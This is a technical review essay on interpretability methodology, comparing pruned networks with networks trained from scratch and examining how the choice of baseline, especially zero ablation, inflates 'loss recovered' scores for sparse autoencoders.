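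In Singh and colleagues' attention model, an induction head has to find the matching image and copy its label. Copying seemed to appear suddenly when they supplied perfect matching only while testing each checkpoint, but it improved smoothly from the start when they supplied it throughout training. Copying therefore appeared suddenly in ordinary training because other parts of the circuit had to develop first. Ablating the copying step at each checkpoint would not have revealed this.

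## Whether networks trained without the part really do better: evidence from pruning

The best possible network without a component does at least as well as the ablated network, but a real training run may fall well short of the best. Pruning researchers have measured this shortfall because training a small network from scratch is the obvious alternative to pruning a large one. A full comparison needs four results: the intact network, the pruned network before fine-tuning, the pruned network after fine-tuning, and the same smaller architecture trained from scratch. Few studies report all four, and the outcome depends heavily on how much training each network gets.

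### Small image classifiers trained from scratch

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, used image classifiers to test two assumptions engineers had long held: that they needed to train a large network first, and that the weights left after pruning were valuable in themselves. They distinguished structured pruning, which removes whole channels or layers, from unstructured pruning, which sets individual weights to zero and leaves the network's shape unchanged.

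They trained the scratch networks in two ways. The shorter training ran for as many epochs as the large network's, 160 on CIFAR-10 and 90 on ImageNet. The longer used roughly as much computation as the large network's, which allows a small network more epochs (at most twice as many on ImageNet). The pruned networks had the large network's full training plus 40 epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 or 20 on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in percent.

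| Network and images | Removed | Intact | Pruned, then fine-tuned | Scratch, same epochs | Scratch, same computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 70% of channels | 93.53 | 93.60 | 93.30 | 93.81 |
| VGG-11, ImageNet | 50% of channels | 70.84 | 68.62 | 70.00 | 71.18 |
| PreResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 80% of channels | 93.69 | 74.66 | 88.25 | 88.65 |
| PreResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 95% of weights | 95.04 | 92.35 | 91.23 | 91.55 |
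| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 60% of weights | 76.15 | 76.09 | 73.69 | 74.91 |

After channel pruning, training the smaller network from scratch with the larger budget worked at least as well as fine-tuning, and far better when most channels were gone. Liu and colleagues suggest that inherited weights can trap a pruned network in a poor solution. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning for 160 epochs instead of 40 brought almost no improvement.

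When pruning removed individual weights, fine-tuning usually worked better than training from scratch on ImageNet. On the smaller datasets, training from scratch mostly did about as well, except in some networks that had lost 95% of their weights.

The table has no results for pruning without further training, but one method that Liu and colleagues tested needs no fine-tuning. It multiplies each block of a ResNet-50 by an adjustable factor and pushes many of these factors to zero during training. Cutting the network to 26 layers this way reduced accuracy from 76.12% to 71.82%, while the same small network reached 73.41% when trained from scratch. The gap is modest, probably because the remaining blocks had adjusted to the loss of the others before they were deleted. Ordinary layer deletion doesn't let the network adjust beforehand, which is why it ruined a trained VGG network.

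Some of these networks trained from scratch still depended on the large one, because its training determined how many channels each layer kept. In VGG-16, removing 60% of the channels left all 128 in the fourth layer but only about 48 of 512 in the eleventh. VGG networks with shapes chosen this way could match the accuracy of evenly narrowed ones that had five times as many parameters. In residual networks, pruning often narrowed the layers almost evenly, which gave no such advantage. Liu and colleagues conclude that structured pruning is useful mainly for finding a good architecture, and that the inherited weights matter less.

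*Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reaches the opposite conclusion about pruning filters after changing how the pruned network is fine-tuned. Liu and colleagues had generally fine-tuned at the lowest learning rate used in the original training, where the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. After 90 epochs of fine-tuning with a learning rate that began at 0.001 or 0.01 and then fell, a pruned ResNet-34 beat the same network trained from scratch. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) also found in its own tests that fine-tuning generally beat training from scratch, especially on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues therefore showed that training from scratch can match a common way of fine-tuning, but they did not show that inherited weights are worthless.

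### Lottery tickets

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked whether the initial random weights explain why some small networks train well and others do not. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give a network random weights θ₀.
2. Train it.
3. Delete the smallest weights, recording which ones survive in a mask m of ones and zeros.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in θ₀ and train again.

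Frankle and Carbin hypothesize that a large network contains a small subnetwork, which they call a winning ticket, that can match the full network's test accuracy in the same number of training steps or fewer when trained from m × θ₀. They usually repeated the procedure many times, deleting about a fifth of the remaining weights in each round.

To test the role of the initial weights, they kept the mask but drew new random values. In a digit classifier with 21% of its weights left, the winning ticket reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times as fast as the redrawn network and was half a percentage point more accurate. The redrawn networks fell below the original accuracy when about 21% of the weights were left, while the winning tickets did so only at about 3%. Both still classified all the training examples correctly with as little as 5% of the weights. In this classifier, the initial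 weights affected how fast the network learned and how well it did on new examples, but not whether it could fit the training data.

These results don't necessarily contradict Liu and colleagues' success with random weights, because the two studies mostly tested different things. Liu and colleagues' main claim is about removing channels. Frankle and Carbin removed only individual weights, often many more of them, and trained several of their networks at low learning rates.

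The learning rate accounts for part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues removed 80% of the weights from a VGG-16 network and trained the rest from either their original initial values or new random ones. At a learning rate of 0.01, the original values gave 92.75% accuracy and the random ones 92.07%. At the more usual rate of 0.1, both networks did better and the gap almost disappeared, with 93.74% for the original values and 93.72% for the random ones. Frankle and Carbin also found no winning tickets in VGG-19 at 0.1 until they raised the learning rate gradually over the first 10,000 steps, which let them find tickets with as little as 1.5% of the weights.

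The amount of pruning matters too. Frankle and Carbin confirmed that a VGG-19 retrained from random initial weights does well with up to 80% of its weights removed, but found that the initial weights become important after further pruning. The threshold varies between experiments. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a VGG-19 retrained this way still matched the fine-tuned one with 95% of its weights removed, but a retrained PreResNet-110 did not match its fine-tuned counterpart.

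Both findings can therefore be true. A moderately smaller network usually trains well from ordinary random starting weights, while a very sparse one may need unusually good ones. If so, its poor performance when trained from scratch overstates the harm of doing without the deleted weights.

### Attention heads in translation models

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruned attention heads from models that translate English into Russian. They took a trained model, multiplied each head's output by a gate, and continued training with an extra term in the loss:

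loss = translation loss + λ × expected number of heads switched on

Increasing λ closes more gates. The gates end up almost fully open or almost fully closed, so the researchers can delete the heads whose gates are closed. They also trained models from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned models. The table reports BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches human reference translations.

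| Heads kept, out of 144 | Pruned during further training | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 144 (intact) | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

Models trained from scratch did worse at every size, although the largest gap was only half a point. Voita and colleagues suggest that heads are less likely to learn important roles when there are few of them from the start. The pruned models also started from the trained full model, which may explain some of the gap. In Singh and colleagues' much smaller model, a head trained alone learned the task almost perfectly but took longer, so longer training might also have helped the models trained from scratch here.

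During pruning, surviving heads that had attended to the neighbouring word also began to track grammatical relations, apparently taking over this function from deleted heads.

Voita and colleagues do not report what happens if the heads are removed without further training. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) found in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* that a large percentage of heads in trained models can be removed with little effect on performance, and that some layers can be reduced to a single head. Removing heads can therefore do little damage even without retraining, at least when researchers choose the heads well.

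### Immediate and lasting damage

Pruning methods usually remove whatever looks least useful, so a network may recover well because the removed parts mattered little. Meyes and colleagues ran a harder test by removing filters from the layers of VGG-19 where ablation did the most damage, then retraining the network. It came close to its original accuracy but never exceeded it, although accuracy was still rising slowly when they stopped after a few epochs. They did not train a smaller VGG-19 from scratch for comparison.

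Large language models can recover from the loss of whole layers after even less training. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for a block of consecutive layers that hardly changed the residual stream. If x is the stream entering the block and y is the stream leaving it, they measured the angle between the two:

d = (1/π) arccos(x · y / (|x||y|))

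This distance is 0 when the two point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. The researchers deleted the block with the smallest average distance, which was usually deep in the network. They then repaired, or "healed", the model by training a small set of added weights on 164 or 328 million tokens, which is very little text for models of this size.

Removing enough layers raised the loss on ordinary text to the level of random guessing. After healing, a brief period of further training, the loss returned to near its original level and rose only slowly as more layers were removed. The later layers had failed mostly because they were mismatched with their new input, which the training could correct.

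Accuracy on MMLU, however, stayed fairly stable until the researchers had removed about 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, or 20% in Qwen models, and then dropped suddenly to the level of random guessing. Healing delayed this drop only slightly. Mathematical reasoning got worse with any amount of pruning. A healed model can therefore have almost its original loss but lack particular abilities, so a researcher who measured only the loss would underestimate the importance of the deleted layers.

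Further training can also erase differences that ablation reveals. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) compares ways of choosing which layers to delete. With 25% of the layers removed, random selection was competitive with careful selection after a short phase of further training, called healing. But with 50% removed, the healed models kept 42.2% of normalized performance when layers were chosen by their effect on accuracy, 31.2% when chosen by the similarity between a layer's input and output, and 20.5% when chosen at random.

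Further training can even reverse the ranking of pruned models. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) cut a 15-billion-parameter model to about eight billion parameters in several ways and measured the KL divergence between each version's predictions and the original model's. Removing only MLP units and attention heads gave a divergence of 5.07, compared with 6.33 when they also narrowed the residual stream. After further training on 1.8 billion tokens, the figures were 0.42 and 0.37, so the version that was initially worse ended up closer to the original.

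### Language models with different training budgets

Muralidharan and colleagues did this further training by distillation, in which the small model learns to reproduce the large model's probabilities for each next token. After 1.8 billion tokens, the best pruned model reached a loss of 2.049, while a model of the target size that started from random weights reached 3.953. Training a model of that size from scratch takes far more text, so the result mainly shows how large a head start pruning gives.

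They then trained a pruned model on 94 billion tokens and compared it with Nemotron-3 8B, a model of similar size trained from scratch on 3.8 trillion. On MMLU, the pruned model scored 63.8%, Nemotron-3 8B 54.7% and the original 15-billion-parameter model 66.6%. But Nemotron-3 8B belongs to an earlier generation, and the 94 billion tokens do not include the eight trillion used to train the original. An engineer who already has the large model can ignore that earlier training, but a researcher asking what a smaller network could learn by itself has to count it.

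Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, made a much fairer comparison and reported all four results. They trained a model with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 architecture on 200 billion tokens, used six pruning methods to produce models about half its size, and trained those on 50 billion more tokens without distillation. They also trained models with the same smaller designs from scratch, on either the same 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion. The intact model averaged 68.6% accuracy on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning.

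| Removed (method) | Pruned only | Pruned, then 50 billion tokens | Scratch, 50 billion tokens | Scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers (Minitron depth) | 41.5% | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Residual dimensions and MLP units (Minitron width) | 33.5% | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Residual dimensions and MLP units (Sheared LLaMA) | 63.3% | 65.9% | 58.4% | 65.3% |
| Attention heads and MLP units (FLAP) | 48.6% | 66.5% | 57.7% | 65.1% |
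| Individual weights (Wanda) | 64.3% | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |
| Individual weights (SparseGPT) | 65.4% | 67.5% | 61.9% | 66.3% |

Sheared LLaMA trains the model while choosing what to remove, and SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights with a version of Hassibi and Stork's formula, so "pruned only" is not pure ablation for either. Wanda only sets weights to zero.

After training on 50 billion tokens each, the pruned models beat the models trained from scratch in every row. The advantage shrank with more training. For the models that lost half their layers, it fell from 10.9 percentage points after 10 billion tokens to 3.7 after 50 billion and 0.8 after 500 billion.

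When the scratch models were trained on all 250 billion tokens, they were ahead in the two Minitron rows and slightly behind in the other four. Xu and colleagues conclude that scratch training can match structured pruning but not the removal of individual weights. They suggest that a sparse network is hard to train from random weights when the positions of its zeros are fixed, which agrees with the lottery ticket results.

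Their figures only partly support this division. FLAP is a structured method, yet its lead of 1.4 points over scratch training is the largest in the table. Its pruned model also had a perplexity of 7.97 on WikiText, compared with 8.28 for the scratch version even after 500 billion tokens. Xu and colleagues ran each setting once, so gaps of around a point may be partly chance, and they tested only one model family.

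The large model takes more computation to train on each token, so two methods that use the same number of tokens can differ in total computation. For layer pruning, Xu and colleagues' operation counts imply that the whole pruning route took about 1.7 times as much computation as training from scratch on 250 billion tokens. Training from scratch still did better, and giving it equal computation would probably have widened its lead.

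These results also confirm that the damage measured right after pruning is a poor predictor of how much further training can recover. The width-pruned Minitron model had a perplexity of 36,762 right after pruning, about a hundred times that of the depth-pruned model (364). After both had trained on 50 billion tokens, the width-pruned model had the lower perplexity, 9.01 compared with 9.41.

### Beating the ablated network and beating the fine-tuned one

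Discussions of pruning often conflate two comparisons. The claim that ablation does more damage than retraining is about how an ablated network with no further training compares with a network trained from scratch without the ablated part. Most pruning studies instead compare a network trained from scratch with one that researchers have pruned and then fine-tuned.

A network trained from scratch usually does better than one that has only been pruned, if it gets enough data. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, scratch models trained on 250 billion tokens beat all the pruned-only models in both accuracy and perplexity. With 50 billion tokens, they still had lower perplexity in every case, but they were less accurate than the models pruned with Wanda, SparseGPT and Sheared LLaMA. A scratch model can therefore do worse than an ablated network when it gets much less data than the original did and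 the removal does little immediate damage.

The second comparison, between training the small network from scratch and fine-tuning the pruned one, is closer. Training from scratch tends to match or beat fine-tuning when researchers remove whole channels or layers, train the small network for about as long as the large one, and fine-tune the pruned network only briefly. It tends to do worse when the training budget is small, when the network is very sparse, or when the large network has already learned from far more data than the small one will see. A better fine-tuning schedule can also change which method does better.

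Ablation may overstate a component's importance even when a network trained from scratch without it does worse than a fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned network also lacks the component, so its success shows that a network can do without it. Either run may fall short of the best network possible without the component, so to estimate how much its absence raises the loss after retraining, a researcher should train the network both ways and use the lower loss.

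Even when there is a large gap in favour of fine-tuning, the component may have helped the surviving weights reach good values before it became unnecessary, like the class-selective units in ResNet-50. Fine-tuning after removal cannot show whether the network would have learned as well without the component from the start.

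## Which baseline an explanation should be scored against

Researchers also compare losses to grade explanations of a trained model, often by reporting the share of the model's performance that an explanation accounts for. Calculating this share requires a baseline loss that represents explaining nothing, and many researchers use the loss after zero ablation. The extra damage from zeroing raises that loss, which can give every explanation too high a score.

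### Sparse autoencoders

Many of the explanations graded this way come from sparse autoencoders. Single units are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give the example of a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder looks for more meaningful parts by rewriting all the activations at one place in the model, called a site, as a sum:

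x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

x is the list of activations, b is a constant list, and each d is a fixed direction. The number f in front of each d measures how strongly that "feature" is present. The autoencoder calculates each f from x with a weighted sum and a rectifier. There are usually far more features than activations, but training penalizes their total strength, so only a few features are active on any one token. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active.

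The rewritten activations never match the originals exactly. The simplest way to grade them is to measure their squared error, but this gives most weight to whatever varies most, whether or not the model uses it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder that used 593 features for a direction with almost no effect on the output after the first token, while an autoencoder trained to preserve the model's output used two. Researchers therefore also put the rewritten activations back into the model, run the later layers as usual and measure the loss.

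### How zero ablation inflates the score

Loss recovered places this loss on a scale from the baseline (0) to the intact model (1):

loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss with autoencoder) / (baseline loss − intact loss)

The score can be written as 1 − d/D, where d is the increase in loss from inserting the autoencoder and D is the increase in loss at the baseline. The same autoencoder therefore scores higher against a more damaging baseline.

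Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 3 with the autoencoder and to 13 when a researcher zeroes the residual stream. The autoencoder scores (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or 91%. But assigning equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, which is better than 13 and would score 20%. Always predicting tokens at their overall frequencies ignores the text completely, yet it would score 50% if its loss were 7.5, a made-up but plausible figure.

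Zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B made its perplexity infinite. With an infinite baseline loss, anything with a finite loss would score 100%.

*Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Google DeepMind) reports that inserting an autoencoder into GPT-2 XL raised the loss from 2.88 to 3.06, while zero ablation raised it above 10. Measured against zero ablation, the autoencoder therefore recovered about 97.5% of the lost performance. The team did not consider it a particularly good autoencoder, since most of its features never became active.

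The baseline can also distort comparisons within a single model. The next table is for a four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. The intact model has a loss of 1.13. Each row shows the result of replacing one layer's MLP with a wider one that imitates it while keeping most of its units inactive.

| Layer | Loss with MLP zeroed | Loss with sparse replacement | Increase over intact loss | Loss recovered |
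|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.72 | 1.24 | 0.11 | 96% |
| 2 | 1.84 | 1.18 | 0.05 | 93% |
| 3 | 1.56 | 1.21 | 0.08 | 81% |
| 4 | 2.07 | 1.26 | 0.13 | 86% |

The replacement in layer 1 has the highest score, although those in layers 2 and 3 do less damage. It scores well because zeroing the original MLP in layer 1 raises the loss by 2.59, six times as much as zeroing the one in layer 3.

If a model trained from scratch without the first MLP reached a loss of 1.30, the replacement in layer 1 would score (1.30 − 1.24)/(1.30 − 1.13), or 35%, against that model. The replacement and its loss haven't changed, but most of the damage in the old baseline would have come from removing an MLP that the other layers had learned to rely on.

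The earlier inequality implies that an explanation's score stays the same or falls as the baseline moves from zero to the best constant to the best retrained network, if all the losses are measured the same way.

### The debate over zero ablation

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) introduced a new kind of autoencoder in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* and scored it against zero ablation. When they announced the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, Leo Gao of OpenAI questioned the baseline. Gao had found that zeroing destroyed a model's performance, so recovering 90% of the loss might not mean much. Gao guessed that GPT-2 would probably recover 90% of GPT-4's loss on this scale, although it has only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's abilities.

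Two of the paper's authors, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, largely agreed. Nanda called the baseline "pretty sketchy" and preferred mean ablation, especially for the residual stream. Conmy said they had mostly used zeros for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work. Zeros were also a little easier to explain, since a mean requires specifying which data it comes from.

Nanda also argued that the baseline didn't matter for their paper, which compared two kinds of autoencoder. This is correct for autoencoders inserted at the same site in the same model, because they share D, so 1 − d/D ranks them the same way whatever the baseline is. The argument doesn't apply to comparisons between sites, as the four-layer model shows, and it doesn't make the percentages meaningful in themselves.

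Even when scores rank explanations correctly, a large D makes the differences between them look small. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists scores between 0.956 and 0.970 for autoencoders on Pythia-160M. If these scores share a site and a baseline, the lowest-scoring autoencoder does nearly one and a half times as much damage as the highest-scoring one, because it leaves 4.4% of the loss unrecovered and the highest-scoring one leaves 3.0%.

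### Converting the loss into training compute

Gao suggested asking how much computation it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss as the model containing the autoencoder. To find out, researchers fit a curve of loss against training computation for models from the same family, then read off the amount of computation at which the loss matches.

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) inserted an autoencoder with 16 million features five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. The resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. Measured against a zero-ablation baseline, the same autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss.

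Both figures can be correct because loss falls more and more slowly as computation increases. Suppose the losses in a family of models follow this made-up curve, where r is the share of the largest model's training computation:

loss = 1.5 + 0.5 × r^(−0.15)

The 1.5 is the part of the loss that training cannot remove. If zero ablation gives a loss of 13, as before, the two scales compare as follows.

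| Share of training computation | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 100% |
| 10% | 2.21 | 98.1% |
| 1% | 2.50 | 95.5% |
| 0.1% | 2.91 | 91.7% |

On this curve, scores between 91.7% and 100% cover a thousandfold range of training computation. The autoencoder in the first example, with a loss of 3 and a score of 91%, would match a model trained with about 0.07% of the original's computation.

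Conmy objected that this measure takes a lot of compute, because it also requires knowing the losses of smaller models. Nanda liked the idea but thought it would be hard to fit the curves precisely enough. Gao replied that smaller models need little compute compared with the large one, and that many model families already include them. Conmy had also argued that results would not transfer between sites, since inserting an autoencoder into an attention layer does much less harm than inserting one into the residual stream. Conmy later withdrew this point, because researchers could rescale the compute figure against a baseline just as they do with the loss.

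The result for GPT-4 does not mean that the autoencoder explains 10% of the model, because computation isn't divided among a model's abilities in that way. Two models with the same loss may also be good at different things. In the language models with deleted layers, for example, loss recovered but general knowledge did not. A model damaged by an autoencoder might keep some abilities that a smaller model never learns and lose others that the smaller model has.

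The conversion also penalizes stronger models more. The loss curve flattens as it approaches its lower limit, so the same increase in loss corresponds to a larger share of the training computation. This is reasonable if the last small improvements in loss reflect a model's most advanced abilities. The penalty matters less to someone who only wants an autoencoder to detect a particular topic.

### What each baseline measures

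Zero ablation and smaller models are only two of the possible reference points.

| Baseline | What counts as explaining nothing | Cost | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | The trained model with zeros at the site | One pass through the test data | Damage from displaced constants |
| Mean ablation | The trained model with average activations at the site | One pass, plus calculating the averages | The value of whatever the test inputs have in common |
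| Shuffled labels | The model's answers, matched with the wrong inputs | Almost none once the model has run | That an uninformed but cautious guess does better |
| Model trained without the component | A network that has adapted to the absence | At least one training run | What the component does in the original model |
| Smaller model | A model trained with less computation | Little if one exists, otherwise a training run | Differences in ability between models with equal loss |

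**Mean ablation** preserves whatever the test inputs have in common, so an explanation can leave that out and still score well. If all the inputs are Python code, an explanation needs the features that recognize Python to score well against a zero baseline, but not against a mean baseline. A researcher studying one task may want this, but the score then doesn't measure whether the explanation includes the features that identify the task.

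A baseline that replaces a component's output with its mean may still do far too much damage. Suppose that replacing a component of GPT-2 Small with an explanation of it did damage of 0.003. If the baseline were the average damage Li and Janson measured in that model, the explanation would score 95% against zeros, 93% against means and 14% against the best constant. These scores might differ less on text more varied than their prompts.

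No constant solves the problem for the residual stream, because later layers get all their information about the text through it. If a researcher replaces it with the same constant at every token, the model must make the same predictions everywhere, and the best it can do is predict tokens at their overall frequencies. In the example where predicting this way gives a loss of 7.5, the autoencoder with a loss of 3 would score at least (7.5 − 3)/(7.5 − 2), or 82%, whichever constant the researcher chose. Nanda's preferred baseline would improve on zeros there, but a high score would still be easy to get.

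**Shuffled labels** are the baseline in causal scrubbing, the resampling method described earlier. Its developers pair the model's outputs with the correct answers to other inputs and calculate the loss. They chose this baseline because they want to explain why a model makes the guesses it does, and someone with no explanation could only propose that the guesses are unrelated to the inputs.

A model that ignores its input and predicts each class at its base rate would beat this baseline. Take a classifier with two equally common classes that always gives the right one a probability of 0.99, for a loss of 0.01. With shuffled labels, half of its confident answers are wrong, and the loss rises to 2.31. Giving each class a probability of 0.5 has a loss of only 0.69, so it would score 70% while explaining nothing. Causal scrubbing largely avoids this problem because resampling usually leaves the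 model as confident as before, so an explanation that treats every input as irrelevant should score about 0. The baseline would be too easy to beat for a method that inserts constants and makes the model less confident. Causal scrubbing's developers warn that their percentage means little as a fraction and can be negative or exceed 100%.

**A model trained without the component** is the strictest baseline for testing whether an explanation captures something that a network of that design could not easily replace. It works best for an MLP or attention block. It adds little for the residual stream, because a network with that stream cut can learn only the token frequencies, however long it trains, so a smaller model is a more informative baseline there.

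The comparison also puts the autoencoder at a disadvantage, because the retrained model's weights have adjusted to the missing component, while the original model's weights have not adjusted to the autoencoder's errors. If the sparse replacement in layer 1 had a loss of 1.35 instead of 1.24, it would score −29% against the hypothetical retrained model, even if it carried much of the information in the original MLP.

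Researchers could let the model adjust both to the explanation being scored and to the removal of the component. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Chen, Engels and Tegmark adapt a language model to an already trained autoencoder. According to IAIFI, an institute for research on AI and physics, they keep the autoencoder fixed and add small trainable corrections to some of the model's layers. Training these corrections brings the model's predictions with the autoencoder closer to its original predictions. Comparing the adapted model with one trained without the component would be fairer, but it would no longer measure how well the autoencoder describes the original model.

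A percentage can also become meaningless when a model trained without the component does about as well as the intact one. If the model trained without the first MLP reached a loss of 1.15, only 0.02 above the intact loss, the replacement, whose loss is 1.24, would score −450%. If the retrained model matched the intact loss of 1.13, the formula would divide by zero. When the two losses are this close, small differences between training runs could change the score enormously. It would be clearer to report two increases over the intact loss: 0.11 for the explanation and 0.02 for training without the component.

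Such a result would not make the explanation wrong, because the original model may still rely heavily on that MLP.

### When the features matter more than the loss

Loss recovered cannot show whether an autoencoder has found the features the model actually uses, whichever baseline is chosen. An autoencoder that returned every activation unchanged would recover all of the loss without explaining anything. Gao and colleagues note that this problem remains even with a limit of one active feature per token, because an infinitely wide autoencoder could give each possible set of activations its own feature.

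Tests on models trained to play board games show the difference, because researchers know which properties of the board the models should represent. Shi and colleagues report that one type of autoencoder did better on loss recovered, while another did as well or better at representing the state of the board. In chess, autoencoders scored 0.48 on a measure of how well single features pick out these properties, compared with 0.11 for autoencoders trained on a model with random weights.

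The random model is another kind of baseline. It tests whether the score depends on anything the model learned, whereas ablation tests whether it depends on the component. Researchers can also randomize part of the autoencoder. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that measured how accurately written descriptions of an autoencoder's features predict when those features are active. Autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values, or kept close to them, scored 0.87, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. A high score on this measure is therefore weak evidence of what the autoencoder has learned, and the loss baseline does not address this problem.

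### What published evaluations use

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues used zero ablation as the baseline for a one-layer language model whose MLP has 512 units. An autoencoder with 4,096 features recovered 79% of the loss, and one with 131,072 recovered 94.5%. They advised taking these figures with "a significant grain of salt", mainly because each further part of the loss probably takes more features to explain than the last. They also doubted that every feature had a single clear meaning.

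Training a model without the component would have been unusually practical there. The researchers trained two copies of the one-layer model and noted that such models are cheap to train. Removing the MLP would have left a one-layer attention-only model, a type Anthropic had already analysed.

Zero ablation remained common in later evaluations. *ProtSAE* (2025) uses it on models of protein sequences, *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) uses it on language models, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) zeroes the residual stream. SAEBench, a benchmark covering more than 200 autoencoders, also uses zeros. Makelov and colleagues argue for mean ablation instead, and Shi and colleagues warn that scores from that work cannot be compared directly with SAEBench's.

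Some papers use different baselines for different measures. *ProtSAE* scores the model's loss against setting the activations to zero, but scores reconstruction error against always predicting the average activation. Gao and colleagues also use the average for reconstruction error. The average is the natural baseline for squared error because no other constant prediction gives a lower squared error. Zero has no comparable justification as a baseline for the model's loss.

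*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) avoids ablation and defines its score as 2 minus the ratio of the new loss to the intact loss. This sets the baseline at twice the intact loss. By this formula, the autoencoder in GPT-2 XL would score 94%, compared with 97.5% against a zero-ablation baseline. The autoencoder that raised the loss from 2 to 3 would score 50% instead of 91%. The post warns against comparing its figures with those in other papers without converting them.

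Other papers report the losses without converting them to a percentage. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) shows the increase in loss for autoencoders and transcoders, which reproduce what an MLP computes instead of reconstructing its activations. Chen, Engels and Tegmark directly compare the model's loss when the autoencoder is inserted with its original loss.

None of these works scores an autoencoder against a model trained without the component. Shi and colleagues list controls that include single neurons, autoencoders trained on random models and autoencoders with randomly fixed parts, but not a retrained model. That baseline seems rare, if anyone uses it at all.

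### What a paper should report

A reader who knows the losses can convert a score to a different baseline. If D₁ is the increase in loss at the old baseline and D₂ is the increase at the new one, then:

new score = 1 − (1 − old score) × D₁/D₂

For the sparse replacement in layer 1, D₁ is 2.59 and D₂ is the hypothetical 0.17. The formula gives 39% when applied to the rounded score of 96%, but the actual losses give 35%, because the conversion multiplies any rounding error by about 15. Papers should therefore report the intact loss, the loss with the explanation and the loss at each baseline, with enough digits to show small differences. After Gao's criticism, Rajamanoharan and colleagues prepared a revised version of their paper that lists the losses so that readers can rescale them.

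Losses can be compared only if they were measured under similar conditions. Two researchers tested the same autoencoders for GPT-2 Small. One reported losses below 3.6, close to the intact model's loss of about 3.3, while the other measured 5.95 with an autoencoder in an early layer. The first had used passages of 128 tokens, the length used to train the autoencoders, and the second had used longer ones. When the second researcher switched to 128 tokens, the results matched.

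*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* gives most of the necessary details. It specifies the site and the replacement value, uses 1,000 passages of 128 tokens held out from the autoencoder's training, and excludes padding tokens from the loss. A paper that uses mean ablation also has to state which text the means come from and whether they differ by position.

Readers also need to know how many features are active per token and whether the researchers added back the part of the activations that the features don't capture. Some methods include this remainder as an "error" term so that the model behaves exactly as before on a given prompt. A test that keeps the error term would recover all of the loss, however little the features explain.

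For a large model with smaller models in the same family, the equivalent training computation and the curve used to estimate it are worth reporting alongside the losses. For an MLP or attention block in a small model, researchers have enough compute to train at least one model without the component. Training several and reporting each loss would be better, because a single run with an unusually high loss would raise the baseline and make the explanation look better than it is.
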